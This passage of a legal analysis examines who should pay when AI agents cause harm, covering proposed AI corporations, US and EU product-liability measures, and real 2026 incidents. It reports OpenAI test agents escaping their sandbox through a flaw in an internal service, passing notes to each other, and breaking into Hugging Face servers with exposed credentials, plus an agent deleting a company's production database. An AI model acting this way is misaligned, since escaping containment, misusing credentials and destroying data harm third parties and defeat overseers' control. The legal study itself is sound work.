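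Part of this problem came up in the animal comparison, where it was unclear whether a bad record should attach to a model or to a single copy. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity that might matter to the law. "Thin" identity links each AI action to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity divides AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can impose consequences on the unit that misbehaved.

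The identical twins Anna and Betty illustrate thick identity. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, which requires knowing how their goals are related.

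Thin identity is enough for most damages claims. The photographer needs to know whom to sue, but doesn't need to know how many agents there were. Arbel and colleagues think the law also needs thick identity, because even careful people cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. They compare the law without thick identity to a system in which Walmart could be liable for an employee's murderous rampage but the employee never could.

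### How an A-corp would work

An A-corp could own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Its actions would depend on cryptographic keys, in roughly this way:

1. A human owner registers the company, and a public register records the owner and a public key for checking the company's digital signature.
2. The owner gives the matching private key to an AI manager, which can then spend the company's money and sign contracts for it.
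3. The manager gives other agents digital tokens with narrower powers. One might inspect network settings without changing them, while another might spend up to $100.
4. When an agent acts for the company, the other party checks the signature and the limits on the token against the register, which takes a fraction of a second.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back to the company and its owner.

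Anything an agent did with the company's credentials would count as the company's act. The company could not argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority, so there would be no equivalent of the disputes in employment cases over whether a worker was on a frolic or a detour. It would not matter how many agents took part or whether they still existed.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's need for money. An agent needs computing power to run, and usually needs other resources to finish its task. If damages empty the A-corp's account, the manager can no longer pursue its goals. The manager therefore has a reason to avoid torts and to give wide powers only to agents that share its goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will lose their money and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like coherent agents, without anyone having to decide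 what an AI agent really is.

This is an ingenious answer to the counting problem, and it looks practical for contracts because a supplier could refuse to deal with an agent that had no valid token. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that strangers affected by an agent have no such choice. They therefore think the law should eventually require AI agents that act in public to belong to registered A-corps. Businesses would have to check the credentials of the agents they dealt with.

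The photographer's case shows a gap in the design. The retailer's agent logged in with a human administrator's password, so it would have had no reason to show an A-corp's token. Arbel and colleagues write that without the company's certificate the A-corp has legally "done nothing". That rule is sensible for purchases, but for a tort it could free the company from liability when its agent used somebody else's identity. The storage service's checks might also miss the agent, because its login would have looked like a person's and the proposal puts no new burden on people acting for themselves.

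Arbel and colleagues want severe penalties for agents that present false credentials, but the photographer would still have to find the company behind the login. A legislature that adopted the scheme should make an A-corp liable for any harm done by software it runs or pays for, whatever credentials the software used. Hosting companies' records could then link the software to the A-corp when the signature is missing.

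### Whom would the shield protect?

Arbel and colleagues would give the owners of A-corps limited liability, which raises Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's warning again. Arbel and colleagues reply that owners could still lose whatever they have invested. Courts could also pierce the corporate veil, making an owner personally liable, if the owner had provided too little capital, mixed the company's money with their own or used the company to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongdoing would be liable, as would anyone who had negligently created the harmful AI system.

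However, the stake may be tiny, because the proposal sets no minimum capital for an A-corp. An owner could also take out the profits as dividends, as Carlton and his partners allegedly did, and leave little for the next victim. Veil piercing is a weak safeguard if courts follow the majority in *Walkovszky*, who held that thin capital was not enough to justify it. Arbel and colleagues want courts to pierce the veil more readily for A-corps, because AI systems are opaque and new companies are easy to create. To do that, courts would need to adopt something close to Keating's rule.

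They also doubt that owners would set up a separate A-corp for every agent, since each would cost money to register and fund, and they point out that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T's customers want to deal with one large company. The taxi owners in *Teller* formed 150 companies, and their passengers did not care which one owned the cab. An agent that works unseen on a storage server is more like the taxi, since customers have little reason to care which company owns it.

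Arbel and colleagues write that making a human pay deters nothing when no human could practicably have prevented the harm, which is another argument for limited liability. That is true of the afternoon when the agent deleted the folders, but less true of earlier decisions about how much to use agents. Lior expected liability without fault to influence those decisions, and thin capital weakens that influence.

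Arbel and colleagues also hope that limited liability will encourage people to use A-corps, just as it encouraged people to invest in companies. This makes sense while registration is voluntary. If the law later requires agents to have an A-corp, owners will no longer need the encouragement, and limited liability will mainly leave some victims unpaid. Arbel and colleagues say they are not dogmatic about this and would accept wider veil piercing, a stronger form of employer's liability or, at the extreme, unlimited liability for owners.

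The developer's incentives also depend on who owns the A-corp. If the retailer owned it, the developer would again be like a dog's breeder, facing only indirect pressure from customers who did not want their A-corps to go bankrupt.

Chesterman dislikes electronic persons but accepts corporate structures for AI systems, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and the usual rules of company law apply. Chesterman would combine these structures with traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for potential harm. Chesterman therefore disagrees with Arbel and colleagues partly about how much money must be available to cover the company's liabilities.

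### Can a penalty deter a company with nobody in it?

Penalties deter a company through the people inside it, since the company itself cannot feel fear. In the eighteenth century, Lord Chancellor Thurlow is supposed to have complained that corporations had no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked. But when a company is penalized, shareholders lose money and may replace the managers, managers worry about their pay and reputations, and employees may face claims or prosecution of their own. Chesterman thinks the corporate analogy fails partly because corporations are groups of human beings whose decisions can be traced to people, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to those who built it.

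Kolt objected to fining AI agents because an agent does not want money unless someone trains it to. Arbel and colleagues answer that fines can work even if an agent does not want money for its own sake. An agent trying to keep a warehouse stocked needs money to buy stock, so it will avoid losing that money if it can connect the loss with its own conduct. They have built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and watch language models adjust their behaviour.

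The simulation is some evidence that models can reason about penalties. It is weaker evidence that an agent that comes across a stray password during a task will consider a lawsuit that may come a year later. The retailer's agent might exist for one afternoon. By the time a court emptied the A-corp's account, that agent would have moved the files and shut down, and the loss would fall on agents that were not involved.

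Arbel and colleagues would rely on the manager in that situation, since it lasts longer than the temporary agents and decides what each of them can do. A manager that had to protect the A-corp's funds might well not let those agents delete files. This could work for a large, long-lived system with a lot to lose. But an A-corp nearly out of money has little left for a court to take, and its manager may gain more from a risky shortcut than from being careful. Human directors of failing companies face the same temptation, but they have reputations and careers that outlast the company.

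The effect on human owners is more predictable. Owners who could lose a substantial sum have a reason to choose a careful model and restrict its permissions, whether or not the software responds to penalties. This supports requiring substantial capital and holding owners liable, even for someone who doubts what Arbel and colleagues say about AI agents' goals.

Another danger is that A-corps that managed their money well could come to control a large part of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could tax them and redistribute the proceeds, and that voters could keep AI out of critical sectors. They also think the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Taxation would work only if people kept enough political power to impose it after the A-corps had become rich.

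### State laws against AI personality

Several American states have ruled out legal personality for AI. A 2022 Idaho law forbids granting personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Judging by these lists, legislators seem to have been at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of lakes and animals as about who pays when software causes harm.

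Ohio's House Bill 469, from September 2025, covers only AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personality. They could not own property, marry, or serve as directors, officers or managers of a company. The people and companies behind them would remain responsible for any harm they cause. The bill will lapse if the General Assembly does not pass it before the two-year session closes at the end of 2026.

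These measures would stop a developer from telling the photographer to sue the agent, although no American court has accepted that argument. The bans in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are less clearly a barrier to Bayern's LLC or an A-corp, because in both structures the legal person is a company and the software only makes its decisions. Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI from management.

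None of these bans on legal personality would by itself have helped Walkovszky. A developer or deployer can put its agents into an ordinary subsidiary with human directors and almost no money, and the subsidiary will be a legal person in all four states. A legislature that wants to protect people in the photographer's position also has to decide how much money such a company must have, or when its owners must pay damages it can't cover.

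## Which model do lawmakers choose when they write rules for AI agents?

Most of the bills on who pays when an AI agent harms someone treat the agent as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, or treat building the most powerful models as a dangerous activity, like blasting. Both approaches come from tort law, but neither compares the agent to an animal, employee, child or company.

People who otherwise disagree about AI policy support developer liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who thinks existing law is enough, told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who wants new legislation, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI agents are "a product" and that their makers should be responsible for reckless design, according to Roll Call's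 *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### Exploding bottles and identical copies

In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a Coke bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a Californian waitress. She could not show what was wrong with the bottle, but the California Supreme Court let the jury infer that the bottler had been negligent, because bottles without defects don't normally explode when people handle them carefully. Justice Roger Traynor would have held the bottler liable even without negligence, and the court adopted that rule for defective products in 1963.

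Escola's bottle was worse than others from the same plant. Lawyers call this a manufacturing defect, and product liability is strictest here because the maker pays no matter how careful it was. AI agents rarely have such defects, since every copy of a model is the same. The photographer would have to argue that the design itself was defective, and American courts usually decide that by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. This is close to asking whether the developer was careful, so strict product liability may be less strict for AI agents than it sounds.

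### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the main federal bill of this type, the AI LEAD Act, on 29 September 2025. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), is assigned to the Judiciary Committee. Like Warner's bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines AI systems as products, broadly enough to include any AI agent. A victim could recover damages from the developer by proving that one of these caused the harm:

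- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless about instructions or warnings.
- It made an express promise about the system that turned out to be false.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used it, or misused it in a foreseeable way.

Only the last of these grounds is expressly strict, and it applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". The bill's detailed rules on proving a defective design refer back to the first ground, carelessness. They require proof of a reasonable alternative design unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not expressly define that term. If courts also require an alternative design under the strict ground, that ground will add little to negligence. If they don't, they will have to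 decide for themselves what makes an agent defective.

Parts of the bill would help the photographer. It covers financial injury as well as damage to property, so the loss of the archive should count. It defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would make it hard for the developer to argue that using stray passwords wasn't part of the design. The rule on promises applies even if the victim never relied on them or heard them. If the developer had advertised that its agent never exceeds its permissions, someone who hadn't bought the agent could apparently hold it to that, which might lead developers to promise less.

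The bill places much less liability on deployers. The retailer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. A use that the developer intended counts as neither, and such an agent is meant to move files. If the developer is before the court and able to pay, the court must dismiss the retailer from the case. Giving an agent far too many permissions is careless but not intentional misuse, so the bill gives the retailer little reason to narrow them. The photographer might still sue the retailer for negligence under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

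If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer has to pay instead and can then try to recover the money from the developer. A shop that downloads a free model from a foreign company could therefore be liable for that model's defects. This is harsh on the shop, but it gives businesses a reason to choose developers who can pay, and it protects people harmed by open models better than any of the rules on animals, employees or minors.

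The bill also makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from the system. This would help a furniture shop that has to accept its supplier's standard terms. But the ban may not cover a clause requiring the shop to reimburse the developer for damages, because that shifts the cost to the shop without limiting anyone's liability to the victim.

Two other provisions affect who could sue under the bill. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, it would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. That could allow the photographer's claim, though it can't change how a developer trained a model years ago. The enforcement section lets individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue but doesn't mention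 companies, while the bill's definition of a claimant includes them. A business whose servers an agent broke into would therefore have to argue about which provision controls.

Other proposals take a similar approach. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Bills in Illinois, New York and other states would treat AI as a defective product if it is unreasonably dangerous or has inadequate warnings, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

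### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. Developers can be liable for a defective product even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

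Under the directive, if a start-up builds an agent on another company's model, the start-up is the agent's manufacturer, and the model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. Warner's AI AGENT Act appears to cover only the start-up. The directive also deals with overnight updates, which fit poorly with the animal comparison. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from a software update within its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

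The directive's most useful provisions concern evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link, subject to rebuttal, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Claimants would therefore not always have to pinpoint what went wrong inside a trained model.

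These rules favour the victim more than the AI LEAD Act does, but they cover fewer losses. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. If the retailer's agent had deleted a family's holiday pictures, the family could claim their value, but the photographer could not. These limits may be sensible for a consumer law, but they exclude much of the damage that office agents are likely to do.

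Developers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That could help the first developer whose agent did something entirely new. The defence would be hard to use for stray passwords now that incidents involving them have been published.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Without a statute like the AI LEAD Act, American courts have had to consider whether an AI application is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI.

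In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court held that the app could be a product because the claims concerned alleged defects in its design, such as not confirming users' ages, rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. This distinction mattered because American law strongly protects speech and has usually refused to treat the contents of books or films as products.

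The companies agreed to settle this case and several similar ones in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling shows that a product claim against an AI developer can survive an early motion to dismiss, which may be enough to persuade a company to negotiate a settlement.

An AI agent should be an easier case than a chatbot in one respect, because deleting a folder is an act that a developer could hardly defend as protected expression. But American product liability traditionally covers injury and physical damage, and a court might regard the photographer's lost files as neither. The court in *Garcia* did not have to consider this because the case was about a death.

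### How does one prove that an agent is defective?

Product law avoids the main weakness of the animal comparison, because a manufacturer, unlike a dog breeder, is normally still liable to strangers after the sale. The photographer could sue the company that trained the model without showing that the company was the agent's keeper or employer.

An agent is hard to test for defects because it has no single way of working. A ladder has one job, so a test can show whether it holds a person's weight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains that AI agents combine open-ended abilities with decisions of their own in unpredictable settings. If the photographer's expert repeated the retailer's job with the same model, the agent might ask for permission, give up or use the password. An agent that behaves well 9,999 times and deletes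 a stranger's folders once could be defective, or it could be well designed and still make an occasional mistake, as human clerks do when they delete the wrong folder.

The AI LEAD Act lets a court infer a defect from the circumstances, much as the jury could in *Escola*. The harm must be of a kind that "ordinarily occurs" because of a defect, and must not have been caused solely by something else. This test is harder to apply to AI agents than to bottles, because people have a rough idea of how often a sound bottle explodes but no comparable idea of how often a sound agent deletes other people's files.

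An expert could use repeated tests to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The expert could run the same job a thousand times with a password left in a note, then do the same with a competing model or a version trained to leave passwords alone. If the first model used the password in forty runs and the second in one, that would be good evidence. But the expert would need the version that did the damage, and developers retire old models. A duty to preserve a model after a serious incident would make product claims much more practical.

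A missing control is easier to prove than a bad decision. *Garcia* was partly about an absent age check, which anyone could verify without understanding the model. The photographer could likewise argue that an agent able to delete files permanently should ask a person first, or should refuse to use any login its user has not supplied. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, similarly lists mechanisms for human control among the factors for courts to consider. Developers can add such controls at modest cost, so liability for omitting them should change what they sell, though it will do less about a model that finds ways around the controls.

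A deployer's instructions may also be the real cause. Suppose the retailer told its agent to finish the job that night by any means necessary and switched off the approval step. The developer would argue that the retailer had misused a safe product, as a car maker would if an owner disconnected the brakes. Under the AI LEAD Act, this defense would work only if the instructions were an intentional misuse or a substantial modification that the developer could not reasonably have anticipated. That may be hard to show, since developers surely expect some customers to be impatient.

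The developer should pay in that case if a better design would have resisted the instruction, but the retailer should pay as well. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, and each one's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm. The AI LEAD Act is muddled on this point because it makes a developer and deployer who both contributed "jointly and severally liable" for the portion each one caused, although joint and several liability normally lets the victim collect everything from either.

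### Reservoirs and frontier models

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held that a mill owner had to pay for flooding a neighbour's coal mine, even though he had not been careless. Contractors had built a reservoir for him, and the water broke through old mine shafts. American courts developed this rule into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

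An office agent would probably fail both tests, because its ordinary risks are to data and money and AI agents are already in common use. A legislature can avoid that difficulty by specifying which systems count.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from July 2026 that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes caused by their AI models. A model bill has no force until a legislature enacts it. This one covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers would be liable if a model killed more than 100 people, seriously injured more than 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over any twelve months. Victims would not have to prove a defect.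 Deployers, users and universities would be exempt.

The bill would also close the gap in California's AB 316 by ruling out the defences that a model acted unexpectedly and that it acted on its own. It would void contracts that make other businesses reimburse the developer.

This is the rule for wild animals, except that the breeder pays instead of the keeper. It suits disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack, because the most important precautions are probably the developer's to take. It works less well when a power company carelessly gives an agent control of its grid, because the bill would give the company no extra reason to be careful. The institute would leave existing negligence claims in place, which helps somewhat.

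The photographer would get nothing from this bill alone. Small losses might count if they add up to the threshold, which can cover a year's damage. Twenty thousand photographers who each lost $50,000 would reach $1 billion, but a court would have to treat the files as property and connect every loss to the same model. Otherwise a developer faces strict liability only when a single incident causes enough damage to meet the threshold.

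The institute justifies the bill partly by noting that no victim, deployer or insurer could absorb losses on this scale, but the developer may not be able to either. A company worth $20 billion could not pay most of $100 billion in claims, and the summary mentions no requirement to carry insurance or hold capital.

Open models get somewhat lighter treatment. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would be strictly liable for five years, and only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. That is far stricter than the law on dog breeders, but a developer worried about unforeseeable disasters would still have a slight reason to release its model and wait for the five years to pass.

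### A hacking law for agents

The Hawley–Murphy bill deals with one type of harm and starts from the intent requirement in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. At the September hearing, Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's agents. The result, he said, would read "like a criminal indictment" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

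The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley announced with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, would however judge the people and companies behind an agent by what they knew and what precautions they took, rather than treat the agent as an employee. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, describes two standards, each carrying both criminal and civil liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

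Roll Call's account differs slightly, with developers liable for "reckless design" and users for "reckless deployment". A company is reckless if it consciously ignores a serious risk, and negligent if it merely should have known better. Prosecutors would find negligence much easier to prove, but some lawmakers will hesitate to attach prison sentences to it.

The rule for operators resembles the known-propensity rule for dogs, and it also rewards people for not checking whether there is a danger. The office manager and the retailer would both escape liability, since neither knew that the agent might hack anything. The rule for developers is closer to the Restatement's "should know" rule for parents, so a developer could not avoid liability by skipping tests.

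Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, would reach a similar result under the existing statute. Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agent hacked someone could claim not to have known that this could happen. On this view, the whole industry shares one free bite and has already used it. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under current law, and the statute's intent requirement supports that view.

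The bill would help the photographer if using the stray password counts as hacking, as it probably should. The hacking statute already defines damage to include making data unavailable, so it would cover the deleted folders whether or not they count as property. The photographer would still have to show which safeguards were missing, as in a negligence case but in a narrower setting. Murphy's main addition is personal risk for executives, who he said could go to prison, according to 葉. Insurance can't protect them from that penalty.

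Reports disagree about whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote the next day that they had announced plans to introduce it. Ohm wanted Congress to go further in some cases, and let victims sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack and make both strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury.

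### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

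That helps the photographer, who is such a third party. The emphasis on outsiders makes sense because a customer can bargain with a developer or choose another one, which the photographer could not do. The draft also treats the developer as the employer.

Stanciuc's summary does not specify what the agent must have done wrong. The word "Misconduct" in the title suggests a comparison with human conduct, but a title can't set a legal standard. If the final text makes developers pay when an agent does something that would be a tort for a human, it will in effect impose vicarious liability. If it makes them pay for any harm, it will be closer to the rule for wolves, and a developer could be liable even for a mistake that a careful clerk would have made.

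A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, S 358, shows how a legislature could write the human test. It would make the developer of a covered model liable to nonusers for anything the model does that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. This provides the legal wrong that the employee comparison lacked. Trahan's draft should include similar language if it doesn't already.

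### The opposite direction

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish documentation about each model and, under the U.S. Senate text, update it within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure. A developer that missed the deadline could lose its immunity if the omission caused harm. Because the deadline for failures starts only when the developer discovers one, developers would have another incentive not to look hard for them. MultiState reports that some state bills likewise protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

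The table compares the main measures as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Who is liable | Standard | Harms | Status | Nearest analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; deployer after a substantial modification or intentional misuse, or if the developer can't pay | Negligence, broken promises, and strict liability for defects | Injury, property, financial, reputational and psychological harm | Senate bill, in committee | Minor, if parents were liable for a bad upbringing |
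| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, including developers of software and components | Strict liability for defects, with presumptions that help the victim | Injury, private property and non-professional data | Adopted; covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Minor, under Germany's reversed burden of proof |
| Future of Life Institute catastrophe bill | Frontier developer | Strict liability without proof of a defect | Catastrophes above fixed thresholds | Model text | Wild animal, with the breeder paying |
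| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operator and developer | Knowledge for operators; reasonable safeguards for developers | Hacking | Announced; reports differ on whether the senators have introduced it | Dog with a known propensity for operators; minor for developers |
| CLAIM Act | Developer | Liability despite reasonable care | Harm that agents cause to third parties | House discussion draft | Employee if the agent's conduct must fall short of a human's; otherwise wild animal |

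## What would each analogy decide in three real incidents?

In 2026, AI agents broke into one company's computers, deleted another company's database and published attacks on a volunteer programmer. The developer ran the agents in the first incident, a business customer in the second, and an anonymous individual in the third. The table shows who would probably pay in each case. These are only predictions, because no court has yet applied any of the four analogies to an AI agent.

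| Incident | Animal | Employee | Minor | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI, if the rule covers harm to computer systems | OpenAI | OpenAI, because its staff had seen warning signs | The agents' own company, then probably OpenAI for its own carelessness |
| PocketOS | PocketOS bears the loss, unless a supplier hid a known danger | PocketOS bears the loss, unless a supplier counts as the employer | Suppliers pay a share if they knew of the habit | PocketOS bears the loss if it funded the agent's company |
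| Software maintainer | The operator, if anyone can find them and the rule covers reputation | The operator, if anyone can find them | The operator, if anyone can find them, for failing to step in | The agent's company, if the agent had to have one |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full abilities, and tried to keep the agents off the internet. In July some of them reached it. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help with their tasks, found login details that its users had exposed online, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded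 four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

The earlier events matter more for liability. In May, agents with tasks they could not finish began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May they had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a security alert led responders to agents in ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop the test. The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI found signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of it, and made repairs. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet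 the next day.

If the law treated the agents like animals, OpenAI would be their only keeper. It would probably be liable even under the one-bite rule, since its agents had escaped before. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another. That would be a weak defence under England's Animals Act, where the knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal also counts. In *Draper v Hodder*, the known-propensity claim failed partly because nobody could show which dogs had attacked the boy. Hundreds of agents were running on only two models, so Hugging Face could avoid that problem if past escapes counted against the model rather than the individual agent.

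The animal analogy's weak point is that the American rules on animals cover physical harm, whereas Hugging Face lost control of its credentials and code. A court that took the analogy literally would therefore award the company nothing.

The comparison with employees gives Hugging Face its best claim. A person who broke into its servers with other people's credentials would commit a tort. The agents did it to complete tasks that OpenAI had set, much as the omnibus driver blocked a rival to win passengers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the research group METR's finding that some agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". That awareness would not put the conduct outside the legal scope of employment, because an employee who takes a shortcut knowing it is wrong is usually still doing the job. Judge Friendly's test also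 favours Hugging Face, since break-ins are a characteristic risk of testing agents' hacking ability. The employer's identity is not in dispute, because OpenAI trained the agents, gave them their tasks and ran them.

Under the rule for parents, OpenAI had notice of the agents' habits and could have stopped them, so the case would depend on whether it took reasonable care. OpenAI can argue that on 5 and 6 July it removed a shared login from new tests and blocked the routes the agents had used, and that they escaped the second time through a flaw nobody had known about. Hugging Face would answer that OpenAI restarted the tests within two days of finding a serious compromise. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some early signals. Hugging Face would probably win, and under the French rule it would not need to prove carelessness.

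The corporate comparison could produce a different result if OpenAI had put its testing into a separate company with little money. Hugging Face would have a claim against that company, and limited liability would protect OpenAI as its owner. But it would not protect OpenAI from liability for its own negligence, so if OpenAI's staff had still designed the test environment and decided to carry on, Hugging Face could probably sue OpenAI directly.

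### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not sued by the end of September. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there had been no malicious intent. He asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, but neither request was a legal claim.

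Business ties may explain this restraint, though that is a guess. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer. Fortune (2026) reported in September on a deal for Nvidia to buy Hugging Face, and OpenAI has been one of Nvidia's major customers.

Others have sued instead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed a complaint in San Francisco dated 29 September, alleging that OpenAI broke a California computer crime law. The law covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy.

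However, AB 316 does not satisfy the hacking law's knowledge requirement. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. The events of May and June are good evidence that some staff knew the agents could get out, but weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents were entering Hugging Face's servers. A court may require proof of that second kind of knowledge.

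LASST must also show an injury of its own, and says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and others about the incident. It wants a court order against further hacking and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole community). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The legal claims are different, but the argument is close to the known-propensity rule.

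*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. This allegation would strengthen the case against OpenAI. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces. Even if that is true, it would be a poor defence under any of the four analogies, because each lab has more reason to expect its agents to escape if every lab's agents do.

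California wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI would pay $200,000 for eighty violations, but a court could count far more violations if it treated each misled member of the public as a separate one. Neither lawsuit asks for damages for Hugging Face. The agents also misused the accounts of customers of two other companies, who may have lost too little to justify suing.

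### PocketOS and its own agent

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how in April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with one command. Railway, a hosting company, stored the data.

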